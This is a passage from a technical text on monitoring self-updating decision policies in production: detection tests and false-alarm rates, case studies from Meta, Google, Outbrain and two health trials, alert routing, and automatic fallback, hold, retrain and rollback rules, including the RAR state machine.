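All these run lengths assume that each day's deviation is independent of the previous day's. But a big story can raise the click rate for a week. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, a month's total varies about 1.7 times as much as it would with independent days. The cumulative sum test would then produce false alarms several times a year instead of once every two years.

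Gwern tested whether advertisements drove readers away from the website Gwern.net. From January to October 2017, Gwern switched the advertisements on or off for the whole site in two-day blocks. Traffic was so strongly correlated from one day to the next that standard tests had little power, so the analysis used a model that included the correlation. The estimated loss of traffic was 9.7%, about three times the maximum Gwern had considered acceptable.

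Weekly cycles cause a different error. If the site doesn't correct for them, they increase the standard deviation, and the same loss of clicks looks smaller relative to it. The site can compare each day with the same weekday in the baseline period, or use weekly averages. If days are independent, weekly averages detect a decline almost as quickly as daily figures. A fall of 0.05 points is 1.3 standard deviations of a weekly average, and a test with the same false-alarm interval detects it in just over four weeks.

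The baseline is also an estimate. After 100 independent days, the estimated mean is typically wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too high by that amount, the false-alarm interval drops from 742 days to about 265. If it is too low by that amount, detecting the fall of half a standard deviation takes 40 days instead of 29. The textbook chapter recommends wider limits to allow for this. In its example with a baseline of 100 observations, the limit for the weighted average has to increase from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended false-alarm interval.

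### FBDetect: finding very small losses at Meta

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 series of measurements for performance regressions, which are changes that make software slower or more expensive to run. One of Meta's platforms has about 800 regressions a year, and about a tenth of them increase processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%. Undetected, these tiny regressions would together waste about 4,000 servers.

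FBDetect finds such small changes by measuring each subroutine, a named part of a program, separately. If a subroutine uses 0.1% of a service's processor time and then uses an extra 0.005% of the total, its own share has grown by 5%, which is much easier to detect. FBDetect measures these shares by taking snapshots of what the servers are running. If a subroutine appears in 8 out of 100 snapshots, its share is 8%.

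The news site could likewise track the click rate of each group of readers. If a group that makes 5% of visits loses a fifth of its clicks, the overall click rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. But the group's own rate drops from 5% to 4%, which is clear within a day.

Measuring so many small parts produces an enormous number of possible regressions, most of them spurious. FBDetect first uses cumulative sums and another statistical method to find points where an average shifted, then applies a series of filters. The table shows roughly how many candidates remained after each stage in one month on Meta's main platform for web code.

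| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Shifts detected | 3,960,000 |
| Remove shifts that soon went away | 10,800 |
| Remove seasonal patterns | 8,500 |
| Remove changes that are too small | 5,100 |
| Merge repeated and closely related reports | 1,120 |
| Remove costs that only moved between subroutines | 650 |
| Merge reports across different measures and times | 210 |

The first filter removes 99.7% of the shifts. One of its earlier versions looked for a downward trend after the rise and compared the latest values with an earlier period. If that period contained a brief spike, the filter could mistake a real regression for one that had gone away. The current version also checks whether the values after the earlier spike and the later rise are similar. Waiting longer would remove more temporary changes but delay reports of real ones.

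FBDetect has a second detector for gradual changes. It removes seasonal patterns, then compares the start and end of the remaining trend. For Meta's advertising services, this detector covers 25 days and reports increases of at least 0.1%. A 0.1% increase spread evenly over 100 days would add only 0.025% in any 25-day period, so the detector could miss it for the same reason that a 28-day baseline misses a slow decline.

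In the month covered by the table, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on that platform, including some from the second detector. Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70 of them, confirming 49 as real and rejecting 21. In 15 of the rejected reports, resource use had moved rather than increased. Most of the other reports were marked as resolved with no record of whether they were correct.

It is harder to know what FBDetect missed, because developers are unlikely to notice a 0.005% regression by themselves. The platform had four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect caught two of them, but developers didn't act in time. In the third, a developer hadn't connected the relevant measure to FBDetect, and the fourth was a capacity problem unrelated to any code change. A search of three years of incidents across Meta found one that FBDetect had wrongly filtered out.

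Yoon and colleagues also compared FBDetect with EGADS, Yahoo's anomaly detection tool. At a tolerable rate of false alarms, EGADS missed 84% of the real regressions. But the test included only real regressions that FBDetect had reported, so it left out any that FBDetect had missed.

Meta also tests changes before release, but *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that these tests can't fully reproduce the scale and complexity of the live system, and calls FBDetect "the last line of defense". According to Meta (2026), FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week, and a software agent drafts a fix for many of them. The agent sends each draft to the person who made the original change for review.

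Readers' satisfaction is harder to monitor than processor use. The data take longer to arrive, whereas processor data are available almost at once, and readers form habits in response to what they are shown.

### Using a holdout to find the cause

An alarm on the champion's click rate doesn't show whether the policy or something else caused the fall. A holdout can help separate these causes. Suppose the click rate was 5.0% for the champion and 4.5% for the holdout, which shows the editors' first choice.

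| Champion | Holdout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 4.8% | Stays at 4.5% | The policy has got worse |
| Falls to 4.8% | Falls to 4.3% | Outside conditions have changed, or the policy is harming both groups |
| Stays at 5.0% | Rises to 4.7% | Conditions have improved, but the policy has not benefited |

In the last case, the champion's own click rate gives no sign of a problem.

The site can apply the cumulative sum test to the daily gap between the two groups. Seasons and big stories affect both groups, so most of their effect cancels out. The remaining noise depends mainly on the size of the holdout. With 5% of traffic in the holdout, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and the test takes about 29 days to detect a loss of 0.05 points. With a 1% holdout, it takes about 84 days, even with the allowance and threshold adjusted for the extra noise.

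Each reader has to stay in the same group for months. If the site assigns visits at random, every reader experiences both policies, and any harm that builds up over time affects both groups. The site also needs to count readers who stop visiting. If the champion drives away the people who like it least, its click rate per visit may rise. A better measure is clicks per reader originally assigned to the group, counting zero for anyone who no longer visits.

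Even a well-run holdout can miss harm that reaches both groups. If the champion favours sensational headlines, reporters may write more of them, leaving the editors with worse stories to choose from. Results then decline in both groups, and the gap between them may not change. Switching the whole site between policies, as Gwern did with advertisements, includes this kind of harm in the comparison, but his two-day blocks are too short for effects that take months to build up or fade.

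### Google's study of users who learned to ignore advertisements

Some harm comes from changes in people's habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", a decline in users' willingness to click on search advertisements, and also studied the opposite effect, an increase in that willingness.

An ordinary A/B test was not enough to measure the gradual change in users' habits, even if it ran for months. Showing more advertisements changes the number of clicks immediately, and the size of this effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. This variation can be larger than the gradual change. The team found it almost impossible to correct for it with a statistical model, so it changed the experiment.

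One solution was to end the test with a period in which both groups saw the same advertisements. Any remaining difference then had to come from what they had seen before. But the team got no result until the main test had ended, which could take several months.

To follow the change as it happened, the team added another group that also received the new treatment but had different members every day. Google drew them from a large pool of users who normally saw the old version. On any given day, this group and the long-term treatment group saw the same advertisements but had different histories. (Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers.)

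Suppose extra advertisements raise clicks from 100 to 130 per 1,000 searches. Three months later, users who have seen the extra advertisements throughout make 115 clicks per 1,000 searches, while users seeing them for the first time that day still make 130. An A/B test against the old version would show a 15% gain. Comparing the two groups that saw the extra advertisements shows that three months of exposure has reduced clicks by about 12%.

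Google tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The direction and size of the shift depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) conclude in *Focus on the Long-Term* that a short-term effect does not always predict the long-term one.

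In response to these results, Google adjusted its ranking of advertisements in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. A policy trained on immediate clicks or revenue would probably have done the opposite. Because the experiments divided users into groups, they could not measure how advertisers or publishers responded.

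Other companies have studied the same conflict. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to track how different advertisements changed members' behaviour over time, because raising revenue often lowers engagement, and vice versa.

A self-updating policy has no fixed treatment to test for three months, but the news site could adapt Google's daily comparison. Each day, it would show the current champion to a few readers drawn from the holdout and compare them with readers who had received the self-updating policy for months. Both groups would get the same version that day, so a difference would reflect the accumulated effect of the earlier versions. The holdout would have to be large enough that each reader was rarely chosen.

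### Early proxies for late outcomes

Long studies are too slow to guide daily updates, so many systems use an early measure that predicts the later outcome, as Thumbtack does with its notifications. Google used its long-term studies to build models that predicted users' eventual response from ad quality. It then added these predictions to the measure it used to judge short experiments.

Each study usually took about three months and supplied one data point, so the models had very little data. Some studies tested similar changes, and if one was in the training data and another in the test data, the model could look more accurate than it was. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore preferred simple, interpretable models. These predicted the effects of many changes to the advertising system, but the team found changes to the page's design much harder to model.

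A proxy can also stop working because a policy has learned to raise it. Suppose the news site wants new readers to return within 60 days, and its proxy is the share who stay on their first article for at least 30 seconds. In past data, half of new readers stayed that long. Of those, 60% returned, compared with 20% of the others, so 40% returned overall.

A new policy increases the share of readers who stay from 50% to 70%, and the old relationship predicts that 48% will return. But the policy used vague headlines to do this, so the additional readers spent 30 seconds looking for information that wasn't there, and only 10% of them return. If nobody else's behaviour changes, the overall return rate is 38%, lower than before even though the proxy improved.

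The prediction failed because the policy changed what a long first visit meant. A proxy is reliable only if the policy affects the late outcome entirely through the proxy and the relationship between proxy and outcome stays the same. A strong correlation in old data doesn't guarantee either condition, and each update that raises the proxy may weaken the relationship further.

The site can check this by storing each day's predicted return rate and comparing it with the actual rate 60 days later. The cumulative sum test also works on these prediction errors. If the predictions stay accurate for the holdout but become too high for the champion, the policy has probably broken the link. If they become inaccurate for both groups, readers' behaviour may have changed for another reason.

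This check can't give a warning until 60 days after the problem starts. For an earlier warning, the site can monitor a second measure that it doesn't use in training, such as how often readers go straight back to the home page after opening an article. In this example, that measure would probably have risen within days.

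## Unusual behaviour: what to watch and whom to alert

Tests for slow decline need days or weeks of results, and the news site makes millions of decisions in that time. Some faults are visible much earlier in other data. For example, if a program stops sending readers' locations, every new record lacks a location, and this can be seen long before anyone could measure the effect on clicks.

Unusual behaviour is a departure from a stated expectation. An engineer who knew that the data should cover 50 American states noticed that it covered only 40. A program could have caught the same fault only if somebody had specified the expected number. An instruction to report anything strange would not have helped, because among hundreds of measures, at least one is nearly always at its highest or lowest level in months.

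Expectations can concern the policy's inputs, its choices, the outcomes, or the system that runs the loop. In each harmless case below, the signal is real but nothing needs repair.

| Expectation about | Signals of a departure | An innocent case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing fields, a feature frozen at one value, impossible values | The feature "Olympics today" stays at zero for two years |
| Choices | A sudden shift in the mix of topics, falling randomness, a probability outside its limits | A new policy has just started learning |
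| Outcomes | Missing rewards, late clicks, more clicks than visits | A headline gives the final score, so fans have no need to click |
| Machinery | Failed updates, crashes, low memory, slow responses | No challenger passed last night's test |

Comparing signals can show what the click rate alone can't, such as whether a fall from 5% to 4% comes from readers or from the program that reports clicks. If the site's servers still deliver 50,000 articles a day to readers arriving from headlines, people are clicking as usual and the program is at fault. If deliveries have also fallen, readers are clicking less.

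Checks on inputs work only if the site stores the inputs exactly as the policy received them. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how this failed in HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. When recent step counts arrived late, the policy used estimates instead. The system didn't record the estimates and later filled in the real counts. The records would have looked complete to anyone checking them afterwards, but nobody could reconstruct what the policy had based its decisions on.

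### Changes in the policy's choices

A policy that learns is supposed to change its choices, so the site needs to know how much change to expect. *Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Abensur, Lempel and colleagues, 2019) describes two checks used at Outbrain, which supplies recommendations to other websites. Outbrain's policies choose the design of a recommendation box, or which kind of content comes next in a feed, and retrain every couple of minutes.

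One check, continuity, tests whether similar contexts lead to similar choices. If the news site shows mostly sport to phone users at 8:00 and mostly arts to the same kind of user at 8:05, the policy has probably learned from noise. The other check, stability, tests whether the policy's choices in the same context stay much the same over a short time.

Both checks need a measure of how far apart two sets of choices are. Abensur and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an action has probability *p* in one set and *q* in the other,

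divergence = the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*) over all actions.

The result is zero if the two sets are identical. Suppose the news site shows politics with a probability of 92.5% and each other topic with 2.5%. If an update lowers politics to 90% and raises sport to 5%, the divergence is 0.008. If it instead swaps the original probabilities of politics and sport, the divergence is 3.25.

In Outbrain's continuity test, the average divergence grew with the number of features that differed between two contexts, as it should. To test stability, the team compared the policy's choices in a ten-minute period with its choices an hour later. The differences were large while the policy was new and shrank as it gathered data.

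The team also tracked the exploitation ratio, the share of choices that match the action with the highest expected reward. It was low at first because the policy was still exploring, but after two days most choices matched. An alarm set using a mature policy's ratio would therefore go off repeatedly during a new policy's first days, even though nothing is wrong. A break in continuity can also have a legitimate cause, such as a law that treats 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds differently.

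Abensur and colleagues show what the measures look like when learning goes well. They don't report a case in which either check caught a fault, so it is unclear how many faults the checks would find or how often their results would be misleading.

Counting actual choices also adds noise. The news site receives about 7,000 visits in ten minutes. If it distinguishes 100 kinds of context, each has about 70 visits, and a topic with a 2.5% probability appears fewer than two times on average. If the topic doesn't appear at all in the later period, the formula gives infinity. The site can avoid this by running the old and new policies on the same stored contexts and comparing their probabilities directly, which it can do before the new policy goes live.

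Counts of how often each topic appears are better for checking that the site follows its own policy. With 10% exploration, the three unfavoured topics should together appear in about 75,000 of a day's million visits, with a standard deviation of about 260. A count of 74,000 or lower would occur by chance about once in 14,000 days. If the site explores less, clicks may rise for a while, but the log becomes less useful for evaluating challengers.

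The site can run a similar check on each topic by adding up the topic's logged probabilities and comparing the total with the number of times it appeared. If editors lock a sports story in place on 1% of visits, sport appears thousands more times than expected, and chance would explain a difference of only a few hundred. This check could have revealed the business rules that Rome and colleagues suspected of overriding random choices at Comcast.

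### Two health trials and their faults

The most detailed field evidence comes from two clinical trials that Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. In Oralytics, 79 people at risk of dental disease used a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days each, and a policy decided twice a day whether to send them a message encouraging them to brush. In MiWaves, 122 people aged 18 to 25 used an app for 30 days, and a policy decided twice a day whether to send them advice on using less cannabis. Both policies retrained automatically, weekly in Oralytics and daily in MiWaves.

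Each team prepared fallbacks, which are safe actions or procedures chosen in advance in case something fails. Every morning, the Oralytics system created a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, which the participant's phone downloaded when the app was opened. Choices for that day used current information, choices for the following two weeks used the latest values available, and later choices were made by coin flip.

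- If the phone didn't receive a new schedule, it followed the last one.
- If the system couldn't create a schedule with the policy, it gave every message a 50% probability.
- If a participant's data were missing or malformed, the system stored the record but left it out of retraining.

MiWaves didn't store schedules on phones. If the learner failed to respond, the program that coordinated the trial sent each message with 50% probability. If an update failed, the trial kept using the previous policy.

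The teams also sorted possible problems by severity. A red problem harms participants' experience or makes the data unusable for research, for example if someone gets far too many messages. A yellow problem stops the policy from learning or personalising its choices, for example if an input is missing. A green problem needs a written record so that researchers can allow for it in their analysis. Fallbacks turn some red problems into yellow ones, because a participant who gets random messages is better off than one who gets none. Yellow problems triggered an immediate email to the developers, who could wait a little before fixing them.

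The Oralytics team had little time to build its monitor, so it wrote six broad checks for yellow problems. MiWaves had 66 specific ones and also checked automatically for too many or too few messages. Oralytics staff instead checked the number of messages on a dashboard every day, according to Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*.

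The next table lists the faults. The numbers of affected Oralytics participants come from *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Trial | Fault | Affected | How it came to light | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Too many requests for app data, so some came back empty | 1 person, 6 days | Automatic check | Records left out of retraining |
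| Oralytics | Malformed app data | 1 person, 2 days | Automatic check | Records left out of retraining |
| Oralytics | Learner crashed twice | 23 and 24 people, 2 days each | Automatic check | Phones used their last schedule |
| Oralytics | Learner lost its database connection three times | 1, 1 and 5 people | Automatic check | Messages sent at 50% |
| Oralytics | Coordinating program sent out blank schedules | Many people | Staff saw it on a dashboard | Repaired the next working day |
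| Oralytics | Data saved incorrectly | 7 people | Not reported | Researchers excluded all seven |
| MiWaves | Learner still counted fraudulent participants whom staff had removed, so it mixed people up | Some people, first day | Not reported | Repaired within a day |
| MiWaves | No data after some participants changed time zone | Under 3% of decisions | Learner received empty or duplicate data | Records left out of retraining |
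| MiWaves | Wrong time of day after a gap in the data | Later decisions for the same people | Developers identified the bug | Repaired within two working days |
| MiWaves | Computer ran out of memory twice | The whole system | Crashes | Previous policy stayed in service after a failed update |

Almost all of these faults lay in the software around the learner, and none occurred because the policy drew a wrong conclusion from good data, so a better learning algorithm would have prevented very few of them. In MiWaves, for example, the learner and the coordinating program ran on the same machine without separate shares of memory, which Ghosh and colleagues say eventually caused both to crash.

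The automatic checks missed the blank schedules because the learner was working correctly, but the coordinating program didn't wait long enough to collect everyone's schedule. Clinical staff noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any messages scheduled and contacted the developers of both programs. The MiWaves team added a check for low memory only after the two crashes. The check later went off once, and the team increased the memory again.

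People also made the repairs by redesigning the requests for app data, restarting the learner and its database, and correcting the list of participants. Trella and colleagues still did not know why the database connections had been lost when they published their account. The developers chose not to fix the time-zone problem during the trial because it was rare and the fallback kept the affected records out of retraining.

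The Oralytics fallbacks covered 109 of the trial's 5,530 participant-days, about 2%, and the two crashes accounted for 94 of the 109. Researchers lost seven participants, or 490 participant-days, to incorrectly saved data, more than four times as many as the fallbacks covered. That fault isn't among the problems Trella and colleagues say the monitor caught, so a list of successful detections can make a monitor look more complete than it was.

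Missing data didn't always indicate a fault. Toothbrush readings arrived late if a participant hadn't docked the brush properly or had a poor connection, and some never arrived because the brush couldn't store them. An alarm for every missing reading would have been useless. It is better to expect a typical share of missing readings and raise an alarm if many participants' data disappear at once.

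Neither trial had a comparison group without monitoring, so the results can't show how much harm the monitors prevented. Falling back to random messages about brushing is also much safer than falling back to random loan decisions or doses of medicine.

### When a check goes off by chance

MiWaves counted more than 80% of decision points with a message in seven days as a red problem for a participant. With two decisions a day, that means at least 12 messages out of 14. If the policy has a 50% chance of sending a message at each decision point, this happens by chance in 0.65% of weeks. The check for too few messages has the same chance of a false alarm.

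With 122 participants and about four weeks each, the two checks together should have gone off about six times. The policy was also allowed to use any probability from 20% to 80%, and for someone whose probability stayed at 80%, the upper check would go off in 45% of weeks.

Yet Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected too many or too few messages. The MiWaves team may have dismissed chance results as harmless, or the check may have worked differently from its description. An owner can rule out a broken check by feeding the monitor a week of fake records with 14 messages and seeing whether the email arrives. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend stress-testing monitors to make sure they catch failures.

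### The load of false alarms

With a single measure, the news site's three-sigma rule raises a false alarm about once in 741 days, which is no burden. But a monitor for all four kinds of expectation can easily have 200 measures. If they are independent and each has that rate, together they raise 200 ÷ 741 = 0.27 false alarms a day, or about one every 3.7 days.

That is 99 false alarms a year. If the site also has ten real faults a year and the monitor catches all of them, only 9% of its alarms are real. Similarly, an engineer told Shankar and colleagues that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Tracking every measure separately for ten groups of readers would give 2,000 measures and nearly three false alarms a day.

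The site could use a stricter threshold. To limit false alarms to one a year across all 200 measures, it would have to allow each measure only one every 200 years. This raises the threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 4.2. After a measure falls by 3 standard deviations, the average wait for an alarm then increases from two days to almost nine. These figures assume that the measures are normally distributed. Real measures often have more extreme values, which cause more false alarms.

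False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised on one occasion. It does this by adjusting the threshold to the number of suspicious measures. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method in 1995. It starts from each measure's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed.

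Suppose the site wants a limit of 10%. It sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 10% ÷ 200.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | No |

If none of the remaining measures meets its limit, the site raises an alarm for the first four. The three-sigma rule, which requires a p-value below 0.00135, would have reported only three of them. On a day when only one measure looks suspicious, the method is stricter than the three-sigma rule because it requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less.

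The 10% limit allows false alarms on up to one in ten days with no real fault, so more than 10% of a year's alarms may be false. A site with few real faults needs a lower limit, such as 1%, which allows false alarms on at most one such day in a hundred. The method also assumes that the measures are independent or tend to move together.

### Grouping alarms and choosing who gets them

One fault often affects many measures. If readers' location data goes missing, the policy may choose different topics and clicks may fall, setting off dozens of alarms within an hour. Grouping combines alarms that start at about the same time and involve connected parts of the system. The engineer then gets one message, with the missing location data at the top because it comes earliest in the chain. The same group could hide a second fault, so the monitor should check all the measures again after the repair.

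An alert's priority should depend on how much harm a delay would do, rather than on how unusual the number is. A feature that freezes for the first time in five years may not affect the choice of headlines, while a small increase in blank pages affects readers immediately. The news site could adapt the three levels from the health trials.

| Level | Example at the news site | Who hears about it |
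|---|---|---|
| Red | Visitors see blank pages, or children see violent stories | The engineer on call, by phone, then a deputy if there is no answer |
| Yellow | The policy has stopped updating | The team that owns the training program, by email |
| Green | One record arrived without a location | Nobody at once, but the log keeps it |

The right alert level can change as a fault continues. At MSN, policies went stale within days, so a missed update could be left for an hour but not for a weekend. SmartChoices applies the same principle by sending an alert when a long time passes without a new policy.

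An alert needs to reach someone who can repair the fault, and it may not be obvious who that is. When Oralytics staff saw the blank schedules, the developers of both the learner and the coordinating program had to investigate, because either program could have caused them. The teams had agreed before the trial who would document which problems. When a fault could lie in either of two programs, alerting both owners takes a little more time but keeps each team from waiting for the other.

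### Facebook: detected in October, repaired in March

Alerting the right people doesn't help much if they can't find the cause. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes such a case, based on an internal Facebook report. Facebook was supposed to show certain posts to fewer people, including posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, with views of posts from those accounts up by as much as 30%.

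The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the ranking problem on 11 March 2022. They also found that the system had failed to reduce the reach of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report called the problem a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks.

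Meta, Facebook's owner, disputed the scale. A spokesperson said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and that they had no meaningful long-term effect. The Verge's figures don't show how many people saw harmful posts because of the fault, since "up to half of all views" refers to views exposed to a risk.

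Both accounts agree that the company detected the problem more than once and that a software bug caused it. According to the internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Engineers who looked only at changes made shortly before the surge would therefore have missed it. The surges also came and went, so engineers could easily mistake a quiet week for a successful repair.

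A rise in misinformation can have many causes, including real events and coordinated campaigns. Checking the system directly might have narrowed the search. For example, a program could sample posts marked for reduced distribution each day and confirm that their ranking scores had fallen. An alarm from that check would have pointed to the ranking software.

### What monitors still leave to people

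*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly from the makers of monitoring tools. The most frequently reported challenge, in 31 sources, was tracing a fault through connected parts of a system, and only a few sources offered direct help with it. Organisational problems, such as unclear responsibilities and missing skills, were second, with 30 sources.

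Software now does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still choose most of the measures, help set the thresholds, and inspect records to find out what went wrong. Engineers still report false, repeated and badly prioritised alerts, which Naveed and colleagues attribute to unsuitable measures and thresholds. More sensitive monitors often create more investigation work without improving the response. Even when nobody has to approve updates, people therefore still have a good deal of work to do configuring the monitor and answering its alarms.

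The review divides a system into five parts: data preparation, the model, software agents, the computers, and the effects on users and the business. No source monitored all five, and eight monitored four. This gap is less serious for a site like the news site, which has no software agents, but most sources monitored far fewer than four parts.

Sources monitored drift in how outcomes depend on contexts and actions least often, with only two examples. Changes in the inputs were among the most commonly monitored properties, and they are easier to measure because nobody has to wait for outcomes. But monitoring inputs can miss a change in readers' tastes if their ages, locations and visiting times stay the same.

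There is also little evidence about how well monitors work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in a live system. Most evaluations measured a monitor's accuracy or speed, and few measured whether it helped engineers or improved results for users.

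## Automatic responses: fall back, hold, retrain or roll back

While an engineer looks for the cause of an alarm, the news site keeps making about 42,000 decisions an hour. An unattended system therefore needs responses it can start by itself. Four are common, and each helps only if certain assumptions are true.

| Response | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall back | Replaces the policy's choices with a safe action or a simpler rule | The replacement doesn't depend on whatever has broken |
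| Hold | Stops updates and keeps the current policy in service | The current policy is still good enough |
| Retrain | Replaces the policy with one trained on recent data | The world has changed and the data are correct |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier policy version | A recent update caused the problem, and the earlier version still suits current conditions |

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) points out that when a group of features breaks, a fallback model built without those features performs as well as it did before, while the main model's performance drops by an unpredictable amount. The news site could keep a backup policy that ignores readers' location and switch to it when location data go missing.

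An automatic rollback needs a reliable measure of quality to trigger it. Arnold, Boston and colleagues note in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) that a typical deployment often lacks one.

A rollback usually needs a hold as well, because the policy's next automatic update could undo it. On 18 November 2025, parts of the network run by Cloudflare, an internet company, kept failing and recovering. Its servers loaded a new file every five minutes, and some of these files were so large that the servers crashed. According to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis*, Cloudflare had to stop generating the files automatically and install a known-good version by hand. If automatic generation had continued, the next file could have overwritten the good version.

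### Drift and corrupted data need opposite responses

Suppose half of the news site's readers live in London and half in Glasgow. Londoners click on politics 5% of the time and on sport 3%, while for Glaswegians it is the other way round. If the policy has learned this, its click rate is 5% (ignoring exploration). One day the rate falls to 4%. There are two possible explanations:

- Glaswegians have lost interest in sport and now have the same tastes as Londoners. This is drift.
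- The location program has started labelling every reader as a Londoner, so everyone gets politics. This is data corruption.

The table shows the click rate after each response.

| Response | After drift | During the corruption | After the location program is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Retrain | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Retraining solves the problem if tastes have changed, but not if the labels are wrong. A policy retrained on wrong labels can't distinguish between the cities, so it shows everyone the same topic. It continues to do so after the labels are fixed, whereas the old policy would have recovered immediately.

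The click rate is 4% either way, but the share of readers recorded as being in Glasgow drops from half to zero only if the location program is at fault.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at Meta. In its example, a new release of the Facebook app breaks the sound, and models retrained on that day's data learn from faulty audio features. When engineers repair the sound, the models get worse again. Held-out records usually contain the same fault, and fixing a bug often takes longer than retraining.

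Blocking every update when some data look wrong would leave a stale model in service. Meta's models can have tens of thousands of features, and some of them are almost always broken. Many of these faults barely affect accuracy. An early version of Meta's check raised an alarm when the share of non-missing values in a feature dropped by more than 30%. It gave so many false alarms that engineers silenced it.

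Shankar and colleagues replaced it with a method that groups correlated features and compares each day with many earlier days. They tested it on two Instagram systems with about a month of data each, against an earlier published method. When both methods were set to catch 90% of failures, the share of alarms that were real was on average 2.1 times as high with the new method.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback state machine

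*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) combines several responses in a set of fixed rules called Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR). RAR is a state machine, so the system is always in one of five states (normal service, two canary stages and two kinds of hold) and moves between them only under stated conditions.

The models in the study are classifiers, and the right answer for each case arrives 800 cases later. In normal service, RAR retrains only if three conditions are true at the same time:

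1. A drift detector has found a change in the model's error rate.
2. Answers have arrived for at least 70% of the 2,700 cases in the training window, which starts at the estimated beginning of the change.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points since before the change.

If the detector finds a change but another condition fails, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model in service. The third condition measures how much accuracy the current model has lost. A new model may not recover all of that loss, and only the canary tests whether it is better than the current one.

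In the first canary stage, the new model handles one in five cases until answers have arrived for 300 of them. In the second stage, it handles every case until answers have arrived for 600, while the old model runs in shadow.

RAR decides whether to promote the new model using the second-stage cases where exactly one of the two models was right. It subtracts the old model's wins from the new model's and divides the result by the square root of the number of such cases. The new model needs a score of at least 1. With 36 wins to 24, the score is 12 ÷ √60 = 1.5, and RAR promotes it. With 33 wins to 27, the score is 0.8, and the old model returns to service. A new model that is only as good as the old one has about a 16% chance of passing, so this test is much less strict than the usual 5% test. With 600 cases, it can reliably detect only differences of at least about 2 to 3 percentage points.

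RAR rolls back during either canary stage for any of three reasons, and the reason determines what happens next.

| Reason for rollback | Hold that follows |
|---|---|
| The new model is less accurate than the old one by more than 3 points | Soft |
| The new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer | Soft |
| The input data look faulty, for example because a feature has frozen or many values are missing | Hard |

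The comparison with guessing matters when drift has ruined the old model, because a broken new model might still beat the old one. RAR also rolls back if answers stop arriving, so a delay can't let an untested model take over.

A soft hold blocks retraining for 1,500 cases, but it can end early if accuracy collapses while the data are clean and enough answers are available. A hard hold blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row have clean data or 5,000 cases have passed. The data checks don't need answers, so they can end a hard hold while the accuracy figures are 800 cases behind.

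Sadeghian and colleagues rejected a simpler rule that would roll back a new model if it often disagreed with the old one. If drift reverses the right answers, a good new model will disagree with the old one on nearly every case, so this rule would remove models that had adapted correctly.

### Why a full cycle takes about 6,390 cases

RAR waits for answers three times between the start of a change and the promotion of a new model.

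| Stage | Wait for answers | Cases to collect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 800 | 1,890 (70% of 2,700) | 2,690 |
| Canary on 20% of cases | 800 | 1,500 (300 ÷ 0.2) | 2,300 |
| Canary on all cases | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Full cycle | 2,400 | 3,990 | 6,390 |

Detecting the change adds to the total only if it takes more than 2,690 cases. The team originally estimated 4,790 cases because it left out the waits in the two canary stages.

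If conditions change again within 6,390 cases, RAR may promote a model that is already out of date. In one stream of electricity data, the detector found a change about every 1,700 cases. RAR did much better on a stream of insect sensor readings, where the documented changes were at least 25,000 cases apart.

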